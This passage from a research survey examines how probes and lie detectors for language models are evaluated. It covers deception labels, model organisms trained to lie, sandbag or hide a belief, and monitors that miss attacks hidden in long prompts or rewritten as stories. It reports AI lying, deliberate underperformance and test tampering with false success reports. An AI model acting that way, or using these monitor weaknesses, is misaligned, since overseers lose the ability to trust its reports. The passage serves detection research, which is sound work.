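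Language models also compensate for damage during a run. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), ablating one attention layer caused another to make up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces some of this to a routine step that rescales the activations, which by a rough average offset about 30% of the direct effect of an ablated attention head. The size of the change also matters. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) shows that setting a direction to zero and setting it to its average can change the activations by very different amounts. One study may therefore report an effect where another finds none because its ablation changed the activations more.

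Recent tests of whether language models use the information that probes find have had mixed results. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) removed the direction of a probe for true and false statements, and the model's behaviour flipped on 18.1% of the statements, so the model was using something along that direction. But the 16 sparse autoencoder features most closely aligned with the probe accounted for only about a third of the effect, while 16 chosen partly for their influence on the output accounted for two-thirds. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined prompts in which a false premise kept the model Minerva-7B from giving the right answer. A probe distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but ablating its direction restored the right answer in none of 25 cases. Ablating the direction of the false answer restored the right one in 11.

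### Floors and ceilings

All these experiments take the probe's score as given, but the score itself is hard to read without a point of comparison. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes two. The floor is the score that someone could reach from a simple description of the input, without looking inside the model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Garg calls the gap between them the headroom and reports how much of it the probe recovers:

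share of headroom = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells. On one dataset, a probe reached an R² of 0.81 against a floor of 0.60, recovering 57% of the headroom. On another, it reached 0.57 against a floor of 0.13, recovering 52%. Most of the large difference between the raw scores disappears once we allow for the floor.

The same correction changes the interpretation of some well-known results on language models. Published probes identified a user's age, gender, education and social status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat with accuracies between 0.94 and 0.98. A classifier given only short strings from the conversation scored between 0.92 and 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so the probes' accuracy cannot show whether the model had formed its own representation of the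 user.

The evidence for truth probes was stronger, but it came only from test data that differed from the training data. For statements comparing two numbers, a text classifier predicted the truth from the wording alone with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.99. Garg then looked at how published probes trained on those comparisons performed on statements about Spanish–English translations. The text classifier fell to 0.49, which is chance, while the probes reached 0.97. The probes must have picked up something beyond the wording, and a held-out test on number comparisons could not have shown this.

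Comparing a probe's score with its ceiling helps explain why the score falls under distribution shift. Garg trained small models to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on noisier studies. The R² of a probe for one internal quantity dropped from 0.64 to 0.40. But the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data held less information, and the share of headroom recovered rose from 78% to 82%. This comparison is useful to a scientist who wants to know what the model represents, but someone relying on the probe as a monitor will face more errors whatever the cause.

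Researchers using the method must judge which simple inputs to count. A more thorough text classifier would raise the floor and could shrink the probe's share of the headroom. For most of the language-model studies, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1. A large share of the headroom also does not show that the model uses the property, a question Garg leaves to causal tests.

### Predicting activations from properties

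Probe accuracies for different properties are not on a common scale. Probes on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the speaker accounts for more of the variation in the activations. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by reversing the direction of prediction. Their encoding probe predicts the activations from known properties, such as the speaker, the speech sound and the pitch. They then leave out one group of properties, refit the probe and measure how much more of the variation goes unexplained.

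Leaving out the speech sounds did more harm than leaving out the speaker, the opposite of what we would expect from the accuracies. This mismatch was greatest in a version of wav2vec2 that the researchers had fine-tuned to identify speakers. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from its top layers, but those sounds explained almost none of the variation there.

The encoding probe can also separate correlated properties. Grammar is partly predictable from the words in a sentence, so a grammar probe might only be recognising words. Shen and colleagues found that leaving out grammatical information worsened the predictions even when the words were kept, so the activations must carry some grammatical information beyond what the words predict. The results depend on which properties the researcher lists and in how much detail. The method also does not intervene on the model. A property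 that explains very little of the variation in the activations could still control the output if later layers give it a large weight.

### Warning signals that the model does not use

A probe can still be useful for safety monitoring if it detects a by-product of deception that the model does not use. Ravichander and colleagues object to using probes to explain how a model does its task, but they accept that probes can show what information is available to whoever uses the activations next. This also matters for privacy, because if a probe can identify a speaker, the activations contain personal data, whether or not the model uses it.

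This reply answers much of the criticism. A probe can be useful for monitoring even if it does some of the computation itself, so low selectivity is a reason to test it on new material rather than discard it. The comparison with a text classifier still matters, because if the probe does no better, its accuracy is no evidence that it will catch deception that leaves no trace in the text.

The reply does not support claims about why the model acted as it did, and it does not justify editing the model along the probe's direction. Some directions that classify true statements well are poor at steering. The reply also holds only if the by-product keeps accompanying the deception.

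An unused signal can also disappear unnoticed. In the review example, more training could set the second number to zero on every input without changing any output. A monitor that relied on that number would stop working, and the model's behaviour would show no sign of it. The first number is harder to lose unnoticed, because setting it to zero would remove the model's ability to judge reviews, unless the model has another copy of it.

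## Uncertain labels, confounds and counterfactual inputs

To test whether a signal accompanies deception, a researcher needs correctly labelled examples of deception and honesty. Deception is much harder to label than a property like grammatical number, because a model that gives a wrong answer may be mistaken, playing a role or trying to mislead, and its words can be the same in all three cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers do not yet have examples they can confidently label as the kind of deception that worries them most.

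### Why deception labels are doubtful

That kind is strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. Applying this label means making a claim about what the system believes and wants. Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a model has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it does. Even on this undemanding view, they find serious problems with existing test sets.

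Some deceptive behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, and would stop if she learned that her opponent had seen her cards. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably acting on something closer to a reflex. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, which are models with hidden triggers. A simple probe reached an AUROC above 0.99 on these models, but if the trigger only sets off a reflex, that score is little evidence that the probe would detect a plan to deceive.

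Role-play causes a different problem. Chat assistants have rarely deceived people unprompted, so researchers often put them in fictional scenes that call for deception. One scenario in MASK, a benchmark for honesty, casts the model as a secret service agent who guards a facility under the White House and has to tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its own rigid posture and calm face, then assured the President that all was well. MASK's procedure labels this reply dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote such a prompt, it very often answered "AI safety researcher".

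A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it was then very hard to talk out of that identity. After a MASK scene, by contrast, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" almost always brought back the Gemini identity. If the model had really come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest.

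An early version of a dataset called Harm Pressure shows how a sensible labelling rule can go wrong. The rule has three steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject in a neutral way, and check that it answers correctly.
2. Ask again, adding that the user will build a biological weapon if the answer is right, and demand a single letter in reply.
3. If the model now picks a wrong letter, label the answer deceptive.

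Gemma 3 27B often picked a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that meant to fool the user would be unlikely to announce it. Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model tended to refuse but had been instructed to give one letter, and that the wrong letter was a compromise. They accept that it might instead have been trying to deceive the user and failed to suppress the explanation. The dataset's creators have since made the prompts less heavy-handed.

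The rule also relies on a correct answer key. In *Did you lie?*, a UK AI Security Institute study, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had a model without refusal training check the exam questions behind this dataset. This checker flagged 30% of the questions as having a wrong, ambiguous or missing answer, and manual spot checks suggested a similar rate. In transcripts from Llama 3.3 70B, it disputed 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lying" ones. If the checker was always right and every disputed label should be reversed, a perfect lie detector would appear to catch only 66% of lies and clear only 87% of honest answers.

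For *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples and had GPT-5 review the labels with full information about each case. The review changed about 25% of the labels overall and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, a model's tendency to defend its own earlier statements. Language models fine-tuned as lie detectors on this data still reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the types of lie in their training set, compared with 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. A detector can score well on held-out data even when the labels are doubtful, because it can learn whatever rule produced them.

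### Attempts to get better labels

Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems and think that all of them help, but that none is enough.

The simplest option is to ignore the model's intentions and look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model makes while believing the opposite. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but a researcher still has to establish what the model believes, so reflexes, role-play and changeable beliefs still cause much the same problems. The narrower target also misses some deception. EleutherAI, a research group that competed in a lie-detection contest in July 2026, points out that an agent on a long task can mislead its user by omission without making a false claim.

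Labels can also come from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is fairly reliable. However, every example labelled deceptive will then contain a written plan to deceive, and any deception without one will be labelled honest. A probe could get a perfect score by recognising text about deceiving people, and it would miss deception that the model doesn't write about.

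Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to hide it, but they still face the original problem of checking that the model has a belief and not just a habit. Or they can study agents doing realistic work, where a model's actions provide evidence of its beliefs that chat does not. For example, if a coding agent alters a test so that its program passes and then reports success, researchers can use the alteration as evidence as well as the report. However, realistic settings also allow more innocent explanations, and today's models may not deceive strategically in them.

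The last option is to build detectors on simple cases and hope that they carry over to harder ones. Smith and colleagues object that nobody can check whether they do without some trustworthy examples of the harder cases, though they do not claim that the approach will fail. They add that a company would want such a check before it halted a deployment because of a detector's warning.

There is some evidence on a smaller step of this kind, from instructed lies to spontaneous ones, which are told without an instruction to deceive. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) studies training with lie detectors, using mostly instructed deception. For Llama-3.1-8B, only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive responses in the held-out test set were spontaneous. The paper reports that its detectors separated instructed deception from truthful responses with an AUROC between 0.90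 and 1.00, but the AUROC for spontaneous deception was only 0.53 to 0.72. Both kinds were in the same held-out set, so an overall score would have hidden the failure. For example, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 on the instructed 91% and 0.61 on the other 9%, measured against the same honest responses, would score about 0.95 overall.

Smith and colleagues also suggest a test that needs no labels for individual statements. Two equally skilled models play a game that rewards lying, and one of them gets a lie detector. If the detector works, that model should win more than half the time. The researcher would still have to vary the game. In Werewolf, for example, the few players secretly assigned the role of werewolf have the most reason to lie, so a detector could help a model win by detecting that role instead of lies.

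### Model organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney and colleagues combined several of these workarounds. They count a model's statement as a lie if it is false and the model believes it is false, whatever the model intends. They first surveyed seven families of public model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. In several cases, the models' creators had checked only that the bad behaviour occurred.

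They then trained 13 organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Between them, the organisms had seven hidden behaviours, including inventing academic citations and deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. Another organism treats the user as a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", the feminine form. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it reasons that it does but should deny it, and then denies it.

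To make each organism, Cooney and colleagues wrote a prompt that described the behaviour, collected about 2,000 questions and recorded the base model's answers under that prompt. After another model made small corrections, they removed the prompt and trained the base model on the transcripts. They kept only test answers whose chain of thought showed the hidden belief.

They had trained the model on chains of thought, so that reasoning could itself have been a habit. They also tried a new kind of question, where the belief would matter without being mentioned. The gender organisms built on the newer Qwen acted on the belief in 78% of these cases, and those built on the older one did so in 60%. An earlier organism from another group, trained to believe its user was female, assumed a male user 23% of the time. The maths organisms reasoned about failing on purpose on 94% of new maths questions.

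Cooney and colleagues tried four detectors. The Apollo probe, named after the group that developed it, reads activations while the model gives its answer. The Did-You-Lie probe reads them while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third uses the model's responses to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions, looking for a pattern in how strongly the model favours "yes". The fourth is a language model that reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought. For comparison, the researchers built a set of prompted lies by giving ordinary models one of 64 instructions or situations that encouraged them to lie about facts they knew.

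The table gives median balanced accuracy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
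| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The transcript reader performed best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. Both probes still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, so part of their fall in balanced accuracy comes from thresholds the researchers had set on ordinary chat.

A further experiment links training a model to lie with worse detection for only one detector, the Did-You-Lie probe. Cooney and colleagues gave an untrained Qwen the prompt for the gender secret, so that it told the same lies on instruction. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its later difficulty. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated questions 0.51, so those two detectors failed on this type of lie even when a prompt had produced it.

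The study also has a circularity, which it discusses at length. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only build test cases from lies they already know how to detect. The study selected lies that were visible in the chain of thought, which favours the detector that reads it. The organisms also came from two closely related models. A model that had learned to lie for its own reasons may resemble prompted models less than these organisms do.

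Cooney and colleagues think it remains plausible that a lie detector will be one useful tool among several, even if it only picks up something that tends to accompany lying. But they consider it far out of reach for a detector to support a claim as strong as "this model does not have that goal, with 95% probability".

### Counterfactual inputs

Correct labels do not rule out confounds. A probe can classify every lie correctly by detecting the instruction to lie. Researchers can find out what a tool responds to by using counterfactual inputs, which are copies of an input changed in only one respect.

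Suppose we write an input as x(t, c, r), where t is the target property, c is a suspected confound and r is everything else. Two kinds of edit are useful:

- A target edit changes x(t, c, r) to x(t′, c, r). The correct label changes, so the tool's answer should change too.
- A confound edit changes x(t, c, r) to x(t, c′, r). The correct label stays the same, and so should the tool's answer.

Counterfactual edits distinguish probes A and B, the earlier pair with identical held-out scores. The activation for a deceptive answer in role-play was (1, 3). A target edit gives (−1, 3), which changes probe A's answer but not probe B's. A confound edit gives (1, −3), which changes only probe B's answer. A tool that ignores the target gives the same answer to both members of every target pair, so it gets exactly one of them right. Its accuracy is 50%, and it gets both right in 0% of pairs.

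Random perturbations, such as typing errors or deleted words, measure only whether a tool is stable under small accidental changes. Probe B might pass such a test easily, since a few misspellings don't turn role-play into ordinary chat. Adversarial examples are inputs changed to flip a model's decision while the correct label stays the same. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) describes its method as almost the opposite of this, with experts making small edits that change the correct label, without targeting any particular model's weaknesses.

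Causal interventions change a model's activations directly, so they may produce activations that no real text would cause. Counterfactual inputs avoid this problem because the model computes its activations from real text. Testing a probe on these inputs shows what the probe responds to, but not which part of the network the model relies on.

### Building a matched pair

Suppose we want to test whether a probe detects statements that contradict what a model has been told. A bicycle shop's assistant has a record of each bicycle's condition, and a customer asks about the frame. We write two versions of the record and two answers:

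| Record | Answer | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| The frame is cracked | The frame is sound | false |
| The frame is sound | The frame is sound | true |
| The frame is cracked | The frame is cracked | true |
| The frame is sound | The frame is cracked | false |

The first two rows are a matched pair. They have the same answer and their records differ by one word, so a probe that reacts only to the answer's wording cannot tell the rows apart. A probe could still classify these two rows correctly by flagging any record that contains "cracked", but this fails on the last two rows, where "cracked" in the record goes with a true answer. Across all four rows, neither the record nor the answer alone predicts the label.

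For a confound edit, we could rewrite each conversation as a formal letter. This leaves the labels unchanged, so the probe's predictions should not change either. We would do this for many objects and defects, and keep all versions of a scenario on the same side of the train-test split. Because we wrote the answers, the labels record contradiction, not intent. A test of lying would need answers the model produced and evidence of what it believed.

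Studies of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, use similar designs. Test questions usually look like exam questions, so a probe may be detecting only the format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched for task, style, length and topic. One prompt in each pair mentions a test, and the other presents a user asking for help. This removes several confounds, though the probe could still be responding to words such as "benchmark". *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) varies the format separately from whether the prompt is a test or a real request, which gives four groups, including real users' requests rewritten as benchmark questions.

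*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* describes a probe that separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of about 0.99 on held-out questions that used the same framings as the training data. On new framings with matched formats, its AUROC fell to about 0.81. That was still above the roughly 0.64 that control directions achieved, so the probe had learned something beyond format, but much less than the held-out score suggested.

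A researcher can also test a probe on inputs that contain the confound but not the target. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) tested published deception probes on harmless falsehoods: sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", a medieval peasant's view of the world, and a deceptive line that the model only had to translate. The probes often flagged these as deceptive.

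*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) takes a more favourable view of probes. It finds that the choice of system prompt used to build a probe explains 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training data explains 2.5%, and concludes that probes capture the intent to deceive rather than the subject matter. This result counts against the idea that probes only learn topics. But a probe that responded to the wording of an instruction to lie would also depend heavily on the system prompt, so the result does not settle whether the probes detect intent.

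### A detector that learned which model was speaking

The clearest example of a confound in this area comes from work on sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In the 2026 workshop paper *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues trained classifiers on text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise pieces of text. These detectors therefore used only the model's output, not its activations.

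When the test data mixed text from several models, the detector caught 89% of sandbagging (95% confidence interval 82% to 94%). When the honest and deceptive text came from the same model, it caught 2% (0% to 8%). The detector had learned to recognise models by their writing. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving similar classifiers only honest text from two different models, which the classifiers still separated with high accuracy.

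The narrow interval around 89% gave no warning of this, because it applied only to the mixture of models in the test data.

Lin and colleagues found a related problem in a monitor that used a trusted language model to rate how suspicious answers were. The ratings rose as the answers became less correct (a correlation of −0.66), so a weak model making honest mistakes would also be rated as suspicious. They recommend comparing deceptive and honest text from the same model, controlling for correctness, and always running the honest-against-honest test. A method they call cross-context consistency caught 67% of sandbagging with a false positive rate of 5%. It works by asking the model the same question in several ways (*Same Question, Different Lies*).

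An activation probe normally reads only one model, so this exact mistake can't occur. But a researcher who took deceptive examples from a fine-tuned organism and honest ones from the original model would create the same confound, because fine-tuning changes the activations. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which reports that probes can catch deception that a model never puts into words, avoids this by taking both kinds of example from the same model. It asks each organism about its own hidden goal, where a denial is a lie, and about the goals of six other organisms, where a denial is honest.

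### What probes for harmful requests learn

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used edited inputs to study probes that detect harmful requests. They trained the probes on final-layer activations from Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. The harmful examples came from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from collections of ordinary instructions and questions. Held-out accuracy was above 98% in every combination, but accuracy fell steeply on harmful requests from other benchmarks.

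They first trained a much simpler classifier that counts words and short phrases and uses nothing from the model. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. So, as with Garg's floor, the probes' high scores were weak evidence that they detected anything deeper than vocabulary and phrasing.

Next they asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". This is a target edit, and a good probe should now classify the request as harmless. Finally they had GPT-4o paraphrase the edited requests, which stayed harmless. The table gives the percentage of requests from AdvBench, one of the safety benchmarks, that the probes classified correctly. The harmless examples used to train these probes came from a set of ordinary instructions.

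| Model | Original test data | Edited to be harmless | Edited and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The Llama probe flagged nearly 80% of the harmless requests when they kept the phrasing of harmful ones, but only 4% after the paraphrase. Across all the benchmarks and models, probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the edited requests. Other types of classifier did about as badly. The probes also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process.

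These results are strong evidence that the probes relied heavily on phrasing and trigger words, but weaker evidence that probes in general cannot detect harm. The training data contained few harmless requests in the style of harmful ones, so nothing in it penalised a probe for using style. The experiments do not show how well a probe would do if its training set included more such requests.

Wang and colleagues also argue that the models themselves understand harmfulness because, when asked, they classified requests with 96.5% to 100% accuracy. But the reported accuracy is for the original benchmarks, on which counting words also works well. Asking the models about the edited requests would have been a better test.

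### Limits of edited inputs

An edit can change more than the researcher intended. "How to make a bread" is not quite English, and the instructions to GPT-4o gave "lauder clothes" as a replacement for "launder money". A probe may react to the odd wording itself. The paraphrases probably read more naturally, so some of the recovery in the last column could come from better English. Some edited requests may also be near-copies of requests labeled "harmful" in a probe's training data, which would make false alarms more likely.

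A useful precaution is to include sham edits, which are similar in size but should affect neither the target nor the suspected confound. If the probe's answers also change after sham edits, the editing itself is part of the cause. People who don't know the test's purpose can also check that the edited texts read naturally and have the right labels.

Even a small, fluent edit to a deception prompt can change the correct label. When Smith and colleagues wrote "Pretend you are Qwen" instead of "You are Qwen", Gemini readily returned to its own identity once they told it to stop. The extra word apparently led Gemini to pretend it was Qwen rather than believe it. A researcher who assumed the two prompts differed only in wording would have given the same label to two different situations.

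Adding counterfactual inputs to the training data can introduce new confounds. If one language model writes all the harmless versions, a probe may learn to recognise that model's style. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* keeps its edited examples out of training for a similar reason, since a model trained on them might learn another shortcut. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tries to remove known confounds from a probe's training data by using elementary facts and answers that conflict with instructions, but this can only address confounds that someone has already identified.

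Testing can't cover every case either. Ten yes-or-no cues can occur in 1,024 combinations, and nobody will write examples of them all. "Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" acknowledges that its method gives only an upper bound on how well a model's decisions match the correct ones, because the model may fail on edits that nobody tried. Before Lin and colleagues compared honest text from two models, a researcher could have matched the topic, length and tone of every example and still missed the cue the detector was using.

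## Test data unlike the training data

Evaluation under distribution shift means scoring a finished tool on inputs that differ from those its builder used. It can expose a confound that the researcher hasn't identified. For example, lies may be shorter than honest answers in one team's examples but longer in another's, so a tool that relies on length would score worse on the second set. Unlike a counterfactual edit, a distribution shift changes many things at once, so a fall in the score doesn't identify the cue responsible.

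### Kinds of shift

Researchers use "out of distribution" for changes of very different sizes. Suppose a builder trains a deception probe on short role-play conversations in which a model lies about facts. The test data could be any of these:

| Test data | Example |
|---|---|
| A new split | Other conversations from the same collection |
| A new dataset | Role-play lies about facts, collected by another team |
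| A new kind of case | A model that hides how well it can do a task |
| A new format or length | A software agent's working transcript, hundreds of pages long |

The first row is ordinary held-out testing, with no shift. The shifts in the other rows often overlap, since another team's dataset will usually have its own format too, and they don't fall on a single scale of difficulty.

*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* gives an idea of how much the choice of data matters. Its probes predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The paper keeps the test data and the amount of training data fixed, but takes the training data from sources less and less like the test data. The table gives the scores of two probes on short answers from Llama-3.1-8B. One reads activations from the model's middle layer, and the other has a more elaborate design that uses attention patterns. A score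 of 1 means the probe ranks the answers as well as possible, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

| Training data | Middle-layer probe | Attention-pattern probe |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Many other datasets, from the same task and others | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.27 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | −0.36 |

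A held-out test cannot distinguish these probes, but after the larger shifts one keeps about half its original score and the other does worse than guessing. The middle-layer probe did slightly better when trained on a different task than when trained on one other dataset from the same task, so a shift that sounds larger isn't always more harmful.

In the same paper's survey of earlier work, 54% of papers tested only one kind of shift, and no two used the same combination of datasets. A claim that a probe "generalises" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what its builders tested it on.

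### Leaving out one dataset at a time

A builder with several datasets can make each of them the unfamiliar one in turn. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for probes that detect malicious prompts. These included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as an email that an AI agent reads. The collection had about 105,000 prompts in 17 datasets. The method, called leave-one-dataset-out testing, works as follows:

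1. Set one whole dataset aside.
2. Train a probe on the other 16.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn, which takes 17 probes.
5. Report the score for each dataset, as well as a score for all the predictions together.

A linear probe for detecting malicious prompts on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, but 0.912 on datasets entirely left out of its training. The share of pairs in which it ranked a harmless prompt above a malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

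Part of that fall may come from step 5. The combined score compares predictions from 17 separately trained probes, and if one probe's scores tend to be higher than another's, the combined ranking gets worse even if each probe ranks its own test set well. The results for single datasets don't have this problem. Six of the datasets came with official test splits, so Fomin could compare accuracy on a new split with accuracy on the same dataset when the probe had never seen any of it, though the two figures come from different samples of each dataset.

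| Dataset | Accuracy on a new split (%) | Accuracy with the dataset left out (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5 | 79.4 |
| Enron | 99.2 | 82.6 |
| Safeguard | 97.9 | 96.7 |
| Qualifire | 95.8 | 77.8 |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5 | 69.1 |
| Deepset | 80.2 | 77.7 |

The new-split scores do little to predict which datasets will lose the most points. Mosscap, a set of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password, has the best new-split score but loses 20 points, while Deepset has the worst and loses less than three. Results on one model also don't carry over to another. Fomin's probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in the InjecAgent dataset using Llama's activations, but none using those of a small Qwen model.

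The probe may have learned to recognise datasets rather than malicious prompts, but Fomin does not conclude that this shortcut caused the gap. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe could classify those prompts correctly by recognising their dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset from the same activations with 89.1% accuracy. Two other results justify Fomin's caution. Accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points across five datasets that mix malicious and harmless prompts, and removing 14 sparse autoencoder features whose usefulness depended on particular datasets hardly changed the combined AUROC.

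None of the seven standard remedies that Fomin tried made much difference. One of them, removing the 16 directions that best predict which dataset a prompt came from, raised accuracy by 21.4 points on one dataset of injected emails but lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, for a small loss overall. Those directions apparently also carry some of the information that identifies an attack.

### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

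The probes that Kramár and colleagues built for Gemini show that a change in prompt length alone can make a detector fail. Users can give Gemini about a million tokens at once, but training probes on prompts that long takes a lot of compute. The researchers therefore trained most of their probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on long prompts as well.

Each harmless long prompt was an ordinary coding question surrounded by related software projects, and these prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Each long attack combined software projects with a request for help with a cyberattack, placed at the start, at the end or just before the last project.

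Even the short test prompts differed somewhat from the training data. The harmless training prompts came from one Google product, while the harmless validation and test prompts came from another. Of these, the validation prompts were unrelated to coding and the test prompts were all about it. The error rates on short prompts therefore already reflect a mild shift, and they might well have been lower on an ordinary held-out test.

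The table shows results for six probes, which differ mainly in how they combine the scores of individual tokens into one score for the prompt. All figures are percentages.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 |
| Average weighted by attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 |
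| Highest value of a running average (linear probe) | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 |
| Highest single token for each of 20 heads | 9.5 | 0.0 | 82.1 |
| Highest weighted average over any ten tokens in a row | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Average weighted by attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

On short attacks, the six are within about five points of each other. The first two miss nearly all long attacks, and the fourth would also be useless because it flags most harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose the fifth for their further experiments.

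Suppose a probe scores each token in a prompt and flags the prompt if the average score is above zero. Each attack token scores 4 and each ordinary token scores −1. A short prompt with 500 attack tokens and 500 ordinary ones averages 1.5, so the probe flags it. If the same 500 attack tokens appear among 900,000 ordinary ones, the average is (500 × 4 − 900,000)/900,500, or about −1. The probe misses the attack, even though each attack token still scores 4, because the ordinary tokens pull the average below zero.

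An attention probe learns to give suspicious tokens more weight, so it takes a longer prompt to dilute the attack, but a long enough prompt still does. If an attack token counts 150 times as much as an ordinary one, the short prompt scores about 4.0. In the long prompt, the attack's total weight is 75,000 against 900,000 for everything else, and the score is −0.6.

Taking the highest token score avoids dilution altogether, but one odd token is enough to cause a false alarm. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold, independently of the others. A prompt of 1,000 tokens would then trigger the probe about 1% of the time, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens would trigger it almost every time.

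The selected probe slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average of the token scores in each window, and keeps the highest average. An attack fills whole windows, so its score stays at 4 however long the prompt is. A stray token that scores 4 usually has nine ordinary neighbours, which score −1 each. With equal weights, its window averages (4 − 9)/10 = −0.5, which is below the threshold.

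The first and third rows of the table support this explanation, because both probes learned their weights by averaging over short prompts. Changing only how the finished probe combined its token scores cut the share of long attacks missed from 99.1% to 1.7%. But the probe with the running average also flagged 75% of harmless conversations about computer security.

The validation data contained no long prompts, so the builders could not have learned about any of this from it. Kramár and colleagues trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the copy with the lowest validation loss, a weighted average of its error rates. Choosing copies this way lowered the loss on test data by an average of 0.008 compared with a typical copy, and by a median of only 0.003. By comparison, typical copies of the best design and of the plain linear average differed by 0.039. For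 many designs, another copy did much better on the test data than the one they kept.

The last row of the table shows that the attention probe handled long prompts when its training included them, but including them made training cost 22 times as much. Attention probes also did very well on public datasets where the training and test data came from the same source, so a builder who looked only at such data would have had good reason to choose one.

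Handling length well didn't solve the other shifts. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that unfolded over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. When another Gemini model rewrote short attacks as stories, the probe missed 42%. No design was best on every kind of test data, not even the much more expensive language models that Kramár and colleagues used as monitors for comparison.

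### Lies of a new type

For lie detectors, the most important shift is usually to a new type of lie. Kretschmar and colleagues built the Liars' Bench benchmark in 2025 to test this. It covers six scenarios and counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. To find out what a model believes, the researchers asked it several times with no pressure to lie. According to a summary by Hopkins and colleagues, detectors failed to generalise from one type of lie to another.

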